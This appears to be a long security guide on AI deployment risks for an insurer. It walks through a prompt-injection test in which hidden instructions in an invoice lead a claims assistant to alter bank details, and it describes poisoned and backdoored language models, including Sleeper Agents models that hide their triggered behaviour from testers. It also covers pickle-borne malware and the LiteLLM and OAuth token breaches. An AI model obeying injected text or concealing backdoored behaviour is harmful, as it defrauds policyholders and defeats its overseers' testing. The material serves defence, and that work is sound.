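| Next test | After any change to the model, instructions or tools, and by 1 March 2027 at the latest |

The developer also keeps the invoice and the full traces of all 50 attempts, because the supplier will need them to reproduce the problem. The insurer should report the problem even though the supplier may reply that prompt injection is out of scope, since a model developer can use such examples to train a more resistant model.

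The weakness has no public severity score, so the team then ranks it by considering what an attacker could gain, who could try and whether anyone would notice. A dishonest plumber could redirect a payment, and the handler might not notice until the policyholder complained. The success rate is 12%, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten invoices is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%. The team ranks the weakness as critical.

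Published attack success rates are a poor substitute for the insurer's own test. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* cites Stanford research in which attacks bypassed the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and of GPT-4o in 57%. Those attacks involved *fine-tuning* (further training of the model). A plumber who sends an invoice can't retrain the insurer's model, so the figures are little help in estimating this risk.

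To contain the weakness, the lead developer removes the connector's permission to change bank details that same day. Handlers now make those changes themselves after phoning the policyholder. The developer also adds a check for hidden text, which will stop the simplest version of the trick. Removing the permission is more reliable than the check, because the database rejects the connector's changes to bank details whatever text the model has processed.

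The insurer then needs two kinds of retest. To check the containment, the developer tries to change bank details with the connector's credential, without involving the model. If even one attempt succeeds, the containment has failed. To check the model, the developer repeats the invoice attack many times in a test copy that still has the old permission. If none of 50 attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate is still almost 6% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success. Even then, the result covers only the wordings that the developer tried.

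Testing can't show that the model is safe from every wording. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment: A Sisyphean Endeavor?* (2026), the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev proved that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. The proof extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which showed that a consistent system built on a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every truth. According to NIST, when a designer adds a guardrail to block one harmful prompt, another prompt can still get past the enlarged set.

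The proof does not show how hard such a prompt is to find. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and designing systems to limit damage and recover quickly, so that a successful attack would require more resources than attackers have. He also says that some prompt can potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure" around an AI system. That seems too broad if it includes the insurer's database permission, which does not interpret language, so the wording of a prompt cannot change what it allows.

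The team changes the status to "contained" rather than "fixed". A hidden instruction could still make the assistant write a misleading assessment, which a busy handler might approve. The head of claims has to decide whether that risk is acceptable and put the decision in writing, as with any other compensating control.

### The AI-specific guidance in December 2026

NIST has two main projects that should eventually help with this work, but neither is finished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. In mid-November the project page, now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed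 the project's status as "Reviewing Comments" and linked to no later draft.

The overlays are further behind. NIST planned to publish drafts of the introductory and predictive AI volumes by the end of June 2026. In May, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that the predictive draft would arrive in the summer. But at the start of December, the project page listed nothing newer than the January outline. The insurer needs the volumes on generative AI and AI agents, which come later in the series. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

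NIST did not change older documents when it renamed the overlays in October, so anyone searching for its guidance should try both "AI" and "SI".

The newest draft, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November, is a catalogue of attacks on AI and ways to reduce them. It includes a new index of attacks on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December. The insurer can use it to choose attacks for its tests, but it is not a set of controls. NIST also still has to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users, according to its report on a May workshop about AI incidents, which it announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

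The European standards body ETSI announced a finished standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI under 13 principles and grew out of a UK government code of practice. It separates developers, who create or adapt a model or system, from system operators, who put it to use. The insurer is probably both, because it built the application around someone else's model. It must run its own evaluations of a model before using it. If it chooses a poorly documented model, it must justify the choice, assess the risk and add other protections. The standard also recommends, but does not require, that developers help operators prepare for model changes, for instance by offering early access to a new version. The insurer can cite this recommendation when it negotiates.

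The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, first published in July 2025, is the most specific about who is responsible for each control. It assigns each one to one or more of five roles, which include the model provider, the application provider and the AI customer. The insurer is both the application provider and the AI customer for its assistant. The matrix also comes with a questionnaire that the insurer can send to its suppliers.

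| Guidance | Status in early December 2026 | What it offers a customer that did not build the model |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft of December 2025 | Security goals for AI, to use alongside existing frameworks |
| NIST's overlays | Outline for predictive AI only | Covers models hosted by a third party, but does not yet separate the customer's tasks from the host's |
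| NIST's catalogue of attacks | Draft of November 2026, open for comment | Ideas for tests |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Finished European Standard | Duties to evaluate the model and justify poorly documented ones |
| AI Controls Matrix | Published and in use | Ownership of each control, and questions for suppliers |

All of this guidance is voluntary for the insurer unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. A small team could keep its existing controls, use the matrix to check who owns each one, and add ETSI's provisions on evaluating models and preparing for changes, rather than adopting everything.

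### Whether existing practice is enough

Security specialists disagree about how much of this needs new controls. NIST leans towards the view that AI needs largely the same controls as other software, and restated it in *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026). Yet Waters (2025) reported in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* that the overlays exist to address vulnerabilities unique to AI. The two positions are compatible if AI changes only some of the controls.

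The dispute was sharpest over the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which NIST used in the draft profile wherever it had found nothing specific to AI. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) gives the example of encrypting a model's weights, which is no different from encrypting any other stored data. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Some commenters objected that the phrase was vague, and others that standard controls do not fully cover the threats to language models from weight theft, attacks through prompts and training data.

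NIST now prefers the wording "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". Under its preferred definition, the organisation's existing programme is still considered sufficient, within acceptable risk. An alternative definition would include a reminder to apply the organisation's safeguards to AI components, their connections and the channels through which they act. The alternative would serve the insurer better, because a misled model does its damage through the connector to the customer database. The encryption example is also less reassuring for a customer than for a developer. Encrypting weights may be standard practice, but the insurer doesn't hold the weights and must rely on the model's developer and the cloud provider to encrypt them.

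Another proposal was to rate how much AI changes each item in the profile, as minimal, significant or substantial, which would have addressed the dispute item by item. NIST prefers not to include ratings, partly because they would differ between industries and soon go out of date.

The January outline is the best evidence for NIST's general view. It covers eleven controls from the catalogue and leaves the wording of every requirement unchanged. NIST fills in one blank, for the timing of scans, and adds explanation to all eleven. But six of the eleven are not in the baseline for moderate risk, so a company that follows that baseline would still have to add them.

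The comparison with software does not hold for every model. In one of the explanations, NIST suggests checking a model's input for system commands, much as developers detect SQL injection. That could work for a model that reads measurements from a machine. But one of the outline's two examples is a system that screens job applicants' CVs, like the one in David C's article. If a language model reads the CVs, no check can reliably separate commands from data.

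For the insurer, configuration management and backup have to cover more items, change control has to cover instructions written in plain English, and logging has to cover prompts and tool calls, but none of these controls needs new methods. Penetration testing changes more, because testers have to repeat each attack and report a success rate instead of a single result. Vulnerability management changes most, because the team has to keep a weakness on record after containing it and retest it when the model changes, even if no scanner or supplier has reported it.

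The insurer's other problem is lack of access, which new controls would not solve. For example, the insurer could not follow an AI-specific rule that required every customer to inspect its model's weights.

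## Checking models and software obtained from others

The insurer can't inspect its hosted model, but it can inspect everything it downloads, including the agent framework and the many smaller packages installed with it. Suppose the insurer also downloads a small open-weight model that sorts policyholders' uploads into invoices, photographs and letters before the assistant reads them. A tampered copy of this model, the framework or any of the packages would run inside the insurer's systems, possibly with access to the credential for the customer database.

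### What hashes, signatures and provenance prove

If the hash of the insurer's download matches the one the developer published, nobody changed the file on the way. But if the file and its hash come from the same web page, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too.

A *digital signature* is harder to fake. The publisher uses a secret key to produce a code from the file's hash, and anyone can check that code with the matching public key. An intruder who replaces the file can't sign the new one without the secret key. *Build provenance* is a signed record of how a file was made, such as which source code and build system were used. PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python packages, supports these records. They let users notice when a release did not come through a project's usual process, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

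These checks establish where a file came from, not how it behaves. A publisher can validly sign a program that has a serious flaw or a model that somebody poisoned during training. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that such checks don't reveal changes made before publication. The other checks a customer can make depend on the kind of file.

| Download | What a valid signature proves | What the customer can check beyond that |
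|---|---|---|
| Code | The publisher released this package | Whether it matches the public source code |
| Model weights | The developer released these weights | How the model behaves in tests; repeating the training would take the original data and a great deal of money |
| Dataset | The publisher released this collection | A sample of the contents; most collections are too large to read in full |

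Customers of a hosted model can't use any of these checks because they never have the files. The host may check the weights before loading them, but customers can't confirm this themselves.

### How a saved model can carry code

A model's weights are only numbers, but some file formats can also store instructions that run when the file is loaded. Many older model files use one such format, pickle, which is built into Python. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. Those steps can include calling Python functions, so an attacker can add one that starts a malicious program on any machine that loads the file, and the model may still work perfectly afterwards.

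Scanners search the steps, without running them, for functions known to be dangerous. No list of dangerous functions is complete, so an attacker may find an unlisted one. The scanner may also read a file differently from the program that loads it. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Their makers had compressed them in an unusual way and left the pickle data broken partway through, and the site's scanner did not flag them. Python carries out each step as it reads it, so the malicious steps ran before it reached the broken part.

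A format that can't hold any steps is safer. Safetensors, for example, stores the numbers with a short description of how they are arranged. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says such formats rarely have significant downsides. Some loading programs instead offer a setting that accepts only weights from a pickle file, but this is safe only if the program has no flaws. In 2025 the developers of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, disclosed that a crafted file could get past that setting in versions before 2.6.

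A model download can be unsafe even if its weights are in a safe format, because it may include scripts that the loading program can run with the user's permission. Attackers can also hide malware as data among the weights, where antivirus software may not check, but the malware does nothing until another program extracts and runs it.

Datasets can carry code too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July that began with a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two flaws, one in how the company loaded datasets and one in how it handled their configuration, to run code on a processing machine. The intruder, which Hugging Face describes as an autonomous AI agent system, collected credentials there and spread to other internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

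### Taking in a downloaded model

The insurer takes these steps before using the document sorter:

1. It downloads the model from the official account of the organisation that trained it, checks the account name letter by letter, and avoids copies that strangers have converted or re-uploaded.
2. It verifies the signature. Many open-weight models have none, in which case the insurer looks for a hash published somewhere other than the download page.
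3. It takes the weights in a format that can't hold code. If the model needs its own scripts to run, a developer reads them first or the insurer picks another model.
4. It scans the whole download for malware, including the small files around the weights. A clean result is weak evidence, but scanning is cheap and catches known malware.
5. It loads the model on a separate machine with no credentials, customer data or internet connection. A document sorter has no reason to contact another computer, so the insurer rejects the model if it tries.
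6. It tests the model on invented documents with known answers, including some with hidden instructions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests comparing several models on the same task, because a compromised one may give noticeably different answers.
7. It enters the model in a register of approved versions, with the hash, the test results and the name of the person who approved it. The application then refuses to load any model file whose hash is not in the register.

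A new version goes through all seven steps again. The register can be part of the insurer's AIBOM, which already has an entry for the hash.

How much testing a model needs depends on what it can do. The sorter can only choose one of three labels, so a tampered model's answers could at worst send documents to the wrong place. A downloaded model that drafted claims assessments would need much longer tests, and even those could miss behaviour that somebody had planted.

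### Behaviour planted during training

*Data poisoning* means adding or changing training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. This can create a *backdoor*, where the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested the common assumption that a poisoner has to control a certain percentage of the training data. If that were true, larger models would be harder to poison, because they learn from more text. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each one started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger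 (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then several hundred random words and word fragments. If the poisoning worked, the model would produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

The researchers trained 72 models, repeating each set-up three times and varying the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. Almost anyone could put 250 pages on the web, whereas an attack that needed a fixed percentage of the data would have required thousands more documents for each larger model.

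The attack was mild, since gibberish is easy to notice and mostly a nuisance. The study does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to approve every claim from a certain plumber, or that the number stays the same for the largest commercial models, which have far more than 13 billion weights. It did find a similar pattern in fine-tuning experiments where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. An attacker would also have to get the documents past any filters the developer applies to its training data.

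Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. A customer who tested such a model only with prompts giving the year as 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training the models against attacks that provoked it taught some of them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers.

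Detection has improved since then for anyone who has the weights. Anthropic reported in 2024 that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to predict with high accuracy whether the model was about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and the internal activity of a model poisoned outside the lab might be different. In February 2026 Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data and searches them for possible triggers. It then checks whether any of them produce the unusual internal patterns that backdoors cause. The scanner recovered working triggers from a range of models.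 It works best on backdoors with a fixed output, such as a particular sentence, so a clean scan does not rule out a backdoor that makes the model write subtly worse code.

The insurer could add this kind of scan to its intake procedure, but only for the model it downloads. For the hosted model, it has to rely on limits such as the connector's permissions.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

Attackers tampered with ordinary software twice in 2026 to reach organisations that build on AI. LiteLLM is free software that lets a program send requests to more than a hundred models in one format. AI agent frameworks often install it automatically, so the insurer may run it without having chosen it.

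The March attack started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran as part of their release process. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and through it they obtained a credential for publishing on PyPI. On 24 March they used the credential to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Both versions searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent what they found to the attackers. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, was safe because LiteLLM's developers had specified the exact version of every package in it.

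PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the LiteLLM malware in the 2 hours 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. LiteLLM estimated that the exposure lasted about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, written the day after FutureSearch first reported the malware, counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably the best, because it runs the catalogue and had more time to investigate before publishing them. They do not show how many organisations lost data, because one company's automated systems may download the same package hundreds of times a day.

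The damage lasted much longer than the download window. In August, two security firms said the attackers had collected credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. According to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*, an independent researcher found that some of the stolen credentials still worked nearly five months after the theft.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March and began to sign its container images. Seven months later, attackers used that process to publish malware. A leaked master key for an internal tool that ran AI agents made this possible. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes how someone at LiteLLM accidentally put the key in a public code repository on 27 May. Colleagues quickly removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.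 It still worked 136 days later, when an attacker used it to enter the tool.

The tool held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, where the company keeps its code. The token let the attacker change any of the company's repositories, and the attacker soon stole tokens from two engineers as well. The table combines Jensen and Wang's account with the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) and Martin's report, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026).

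| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker points the release process at a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI" |
| 11:39 | Malicious version 1.107.0 begins to appear on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious container images appear |
| 12:06 | An outside researcher reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
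| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the container images |
| About 16:10 | The attacker has begun trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials |

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes faster, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start it and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

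Martin reports that the package was online for about two hours and that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The attacker tested which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials gave access to, which is typical of criminals who run models at someone else's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

Checking a signature would not have helped, because LiteLLM's own release process "built, signed and published" the malware.

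LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, so attackers have no key to steal, but this change would not have stopped an attacker who controlled the signing process. Build provenance would have helped only if it recorded which repository the code came from and customers noticed the extra hyphen.

Comparing the package with the public source code would have worked better. Singh (2026) did this in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* and found files that were not in LiteLLM's public code. But Singh also found small differences that legitimate releases shared, so an automatic comparison would have raised false alarms about those releases.

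### Three defences against the October release

Pinning means telling the installer to use one exact version of a package instead of the newest. A customer that had pinned version 1.106.2 would have been safe on 21 October unless a developer upgraded during those two hours. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations in March were unpinned. The pins also have to cover packages that other packages install. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious March versions. Pinning the agent framework alone might therefore not have protected the insurer.

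A pin should include the file's hash as well as its version number, because an attacker may be able to add or swap files under an old number. Willison quotes PyPI's July 2026 announcement that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which partly prevents this. Hashes also protect against copies swapped elsewhere, such as Cursor's tampered extension.

With a waiting period, the installer ignores any release younger than a set age. PyPI gives three days as an example, and the common installers pip and uv can enforce a limit. Even a one-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions in March and October, since PyPI quarantined each within three hours. Waiting works because security researchers examine new releases without waiting for customers to install them. It would not stop malware that nobody noticed until the period had ended. The waiting period also has to cover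 container images, which pip's and uv's settings do not control, because the October attacker replaced the image labelled "latest".

An isolated build assembles the application on a machine that holds no credentials and can connect only to the package catalogue. The October malware would have found nothing to steal there and no way to send data out. But the build would have copied the malware into the finished application. The malware ran whenever any Python program started, even one that never used LiteLLM, as Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) also reported in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. Once the insurer put the application into service, the malware could have read the platform key and the connector's credential. The insurer must therefore also restrict which outside addresses the running application can contact.

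The insurer should start with pinning and a waiting period, because both take little effort and either would probably have been enough in October. Isolation limits the harm when they fail. If isolation fails too, there is little time to react. A customer that learned of the malware when PyPI quarantined it had less than three hours to replace its keys before the attacker was trying stolen keys.

### When waiting is the greater risk

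A waiting period also delays repairs. In September, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) described a flaw in LiteLLM that let anyone open a session with a made-up access token, and confirmed that it worked on hundreds of installations reachable from the internet. A customer who waited three days before installing the repaired version would have left such an installation open to attack for three more days.

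Those days have become more dangerous because attackers can use AI to compare a new release with the previous one and work out which flaw it fixes. LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attacks begin when it publishes a fix, even before it announces the flaw. After fixing a critical flaw in its paid edition on 6 October, it gave the fix privately to paying customers and did not release it publicly until 27 October. LiteLLM considers the trial a success, but it kept the fix private a week longer than planned because it struggled to make sure that every affected customer knew of the fix and had installed it. Customers who missed the message stayed vulnerable for three weeks without any public warning.

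PyPI recommends combining the waiting period with a tool that checks for known flaws, so that security updates can skip the wait. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, do this by default. They can identify a security update only if someone has announced the flaw, so a fix for an unannounced flaw is still delayed.

The insurer could set a default wait of one day before installing new versions. That would have been long enough to avoid both LiteLLM attacks, though two attacks on one package are weak evidence for any exact number. When a fix is urgent, the lead developer first checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw. If LiteLLM accepts connections only from the insurer's own application, the fix for a flaw that requires direct access can probably wait the day. If the flaw is exposed to the internet, the developer immediately blocks outside access, tries the new version on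 an isolated machine and installs it the same day, with its hash pinned.

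## Limiting the access and data given to suppliers and AI agents

The malicious LiteLLM releases caused damage by using credentials they found on customers' machines. Suppliers also hold customers' credentials, as Fireworks did, and an AI agent uses a credential every time it reads or changes a record. The insurer can't prevent every theft or prompt injection, but it can limit what each credential gives access to and how much data a thief could reach with it.

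### How an outside application gets a token

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets users give outside applications access without sharing their login details, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator. For example, one of the insurer's managers could use OAuth to let an AI scheduling tool read her work calendar.

1. The tool sends her to the login page of the company that hosts the calendar, such as Google.
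2. She logs in there with her password and a second factor, such as a code from her phone. The tool sees neither.
3. Google lists the permissions that the tool is requesting, called *scopes*. One scope might cover reading the calendar, and another reading and sending email.
4. She approves, and Google issues the tool an *access token*, a string of characters that carries those permissions.
5. The tool presents the token with every request. Google checks only the token, so the tool keeps working while she is on holiday.

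An access token often lasts about an hour. The tool may also receive a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for new access tokens for months or until somebody cancels it. An administrator can approve an application once for the whole company and can usually stop employees from approving applications themselves.

Multi-factor login doesn't stop a thief who has a copy of a token, because the token shows that the login has already taken place. Konthalapally points out in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* that the tokens stolen from Drift in 2025 bypassed multi-factor login completely. Changing the password may not help either, because some services continue to accept existing tokens. An *API key*, a fixed secret that a customer pastes into a supplier's settings, has the same weakness and often never expires.

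### What four suppliers held

Between August 2025 and October 2026, attackers stole tokens or keys from four suppliers and used them to get into other companies' accounts.

| Incident | What the supplier held | What it opened | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Tokens for customers' Salesforce accounts and some email accounts | Customer records, support cases, email | More than 700 organisations potentially affected |
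| Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026 | A token for a Vercel employee's Google work account | That account, then Vercel's internal systems | Readable settings of a limited group of Vercel's customers |
| Klue, June 2026 | Tokens for customers' Salesforce, Gong and other accounts | Sales records and contacts | More than a dozen companies confirmed |
| OpenCode, October 2026 | Customers' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | Use of the models at the customers' expense | 1.4% of the users of one service |

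Drift is a website chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. From 8 to 18 August 2025, attackers used Drift's Salesforce access tokens to export records, then searched them for passwords and cloud keys (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). Google counted more than 700 affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift's email tokens to read a very small number of accounts. Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift as potentially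 stolen.

The network company Cloudflare (2025) published a minute-by-minute account of how an intruder stole its data from Salesforce. The intruder entered the account on 12 August and over the next few days counted records, studied how the support team worked and checked how much data the system would release at a time. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. It doesn't ask customers to put secrets in support cases, but it found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text.

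Context.ai, a small AI company, offered an office suite whose agents could act in users' other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel's Google settings had apparently allowed this. In March 2026 an intruder got into Context.ai's cloud servers and probably copied users' tokens. Context.ai informed one customer and shut the servers down, but the shutdown could not cancel tokens that Google still accepted. Context.ai learned of the token theft only in April, from information Vercel provided.

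Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to reach Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading it back. The attacker read variables without that mark. One Vercel customer said that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, but Trend Micro notes that this rests on a single source.

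Klue gathers information about its customers' competitors and feeds it into their sales software. According to the outside investigators' findings in Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an attacker used a stolen GitHub token on 11 June to add code to the service that connects Klue to other companies' software. The code collected customers' access and refresh tokens. Salesforce warned Klue the next day, although Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, credits an affected customer with noticing first. The investigators could not establish how the attacker got the GitHub token. The security company Huntress (2026), itself a victim, had earlier traced the break-in to a credential that Klue had created for a prototype, then abandoned without disabling. That credential may be the stolen GitHub token, but Klue's summary doesn't make this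 clear.

The attacker stole contact details, price quotes and sales notes from Huntress. Huntress believes the attacker exported everything within reach, because the stolen files included empty records from a payment integration that it had installed but never used. But permissions limited some exports. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) found requests that failed because the account behind the token wasn't allowed to read a particular table.

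OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. Its online service, Console, lets a team share AI models without giving each member the keys, so Console has to store the keys itself (Poireault, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, 2026). On the night of 16 October, intruders got into an old system that OpenCode was retiring. Users reported unexpected charges of hundreds of dollars, and some of more than 1,000 dollars (InternetUA, *Чергова діра в безпеці*, 2026, based on TechCrunch's coverage). Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they believed the attackers had. OpenCode has not explained how the intruders got in or how it had stored the keys (Bot Mutiny, *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users*, 2026). Developers who used only the software on their own computers were unaffected, because OpenCode never receives their keys.

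A customer that assessed these suppliers by the data they stored would probably have rated most of them as low risk. Klue, for example, found no evidence that anyone had touched the content customers kept on its platform, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). The damage came from the access that the credentials gave to other systems. Some of that access was unnecessary. Klue no longer needed its prototype's credential, if Huntress is right, and an office suite rarely needs every permission on a work account. The insurer can easily remove such access once it finds it in its credential register.

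### An agent that reads strangers' text

Least privilege assumes that the person who holds a permission decides when to use it. A claims handler at the insurer is allowed to edit any customer's record because the insurer trusts handlers not to do so at a plumber's request. If the assistant works with the handler's permissions and reads the plumber's invoice, an instruction hidden in the invoice could make the assistant use those permissions. Anyone who can submit an invoice might then be able to use the handler's permissions, and an auditor checking the list of permissions would find no change.

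Security engineers call this a *confused deputy* problem. Someone with few rights gets a program with more rights to act for them, as ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* explains. In ordinary software, developers can usually fix this by making the program check who it is acting for. A language model can't reliably make that check because it receives the handler's request and the plumber's text together.

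David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Because prompt injection may never be fully removed, he advises designers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes his further point that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

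Experiments from 2025 support this view. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou and colleagues, describes a public competition in which participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios, for instance by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. Only about 3% of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, but that was more than 60,000 successes, and each attempt took very little effort. The researchers then tried a selection of the strongest attacks on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and larger or more capable models were not reliably safer.

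*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. In their inventors' published tests, most of the defences had stopped almost every attack, largely because those tests used fixed lists of attacks. When the new study adapted its attacks to each defence, using automated searches and human testers, the attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

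These attackers had an advantage over a dishonest plumber because they could try repeatedly and see the result each time. Models have also improved. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 working in a web browser with new safeguards. The company was testing its own product, but it still called 1% a meaningful risk. Newer models may do better. A lower rate would justify the insurer giving the assistant more useful work, but not access to every customer record, because one successful attack could expose them all.

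### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

The insurer can start by giving the assistant its own account instead of a handler's. It can then remove a permission from the assistant without affecting any employee, and use the database log to see which changes the assistant made. However, every agent adds another account to manage, and some suppliers charge for each account or allow connections only through an employee's account. A separate account also adds little protection if someone gives it administrator rights to get a project working and never reduces them. Attackers often find leftover accounts with no clear owner, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), so each agent's account needs a named owner and should close on a set date unless the owner renews it.

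Organisations can also limit what a credential allows and how long it works. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare began weekly replacement of the secrets for every service connected to its Salesforce account. Klue banned the type of GitHub token that the attacker had used and moved to credentials that expire automatically. Frequent replacement requires a system to issue the new credentials, and if that system fails, the agent stops working. Replacement also helps less if the thief obtains a refresh token, as happened at Klue, because a refresh token can be used to get new credentials.

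Employees can undo this work by granting broad permissions, as the Vercel employee did. The insurer's administrator should therefore require approval before staff connect any outside application to a work account. Staff will have to wait, and an impatient employee may use a personal account instead, where the insurer can't see the connection.

#### Restricting where a token works

A network restriction makes a service reject tokens sent from any internet address not on an approved list. The login company Okta also used Drift, and someone tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attempt failed because it came from an unapproved address. Okta sells security products and benefits from telling this story, but the comparison with other Drift customers is still persuasive. The same control later protected Okta when attackers stole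 tokens from Gainsight, another supplier, whose breach exposed more than 200 organisations.

CyberScoop reports that many companies don't set up these restrictions because the work is manual and needs every supplier's cooperation. Drift and Gainsight had both made their address ranges available before the thefts, so their customers could have used these restrictions with Salesforce. But Okta says many online services don't support them. Okta also had to route all its employees' connections through a company network with fixed addresses to restrict their access in the same way.

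Limiting a token to approved addresses doesn't stop an intruder who works from one of them. Klue's attacker could run code inside the service that customers had connected to their accounts, so a list of Klue's addresses might not have stopped every request. A stronger method binds the token to the program that requested it. The program proves with each request that it holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless without the key. Both companies' software must support this method, and it doesn't help if the intruder steals the key or controls the program.

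#### Checking permissions outside the model

The insurer's database already blocks the connector from changing bank details, whatever text an invoice contains. Similar checks in ordinary code outside the model can cover far more than this one permission.

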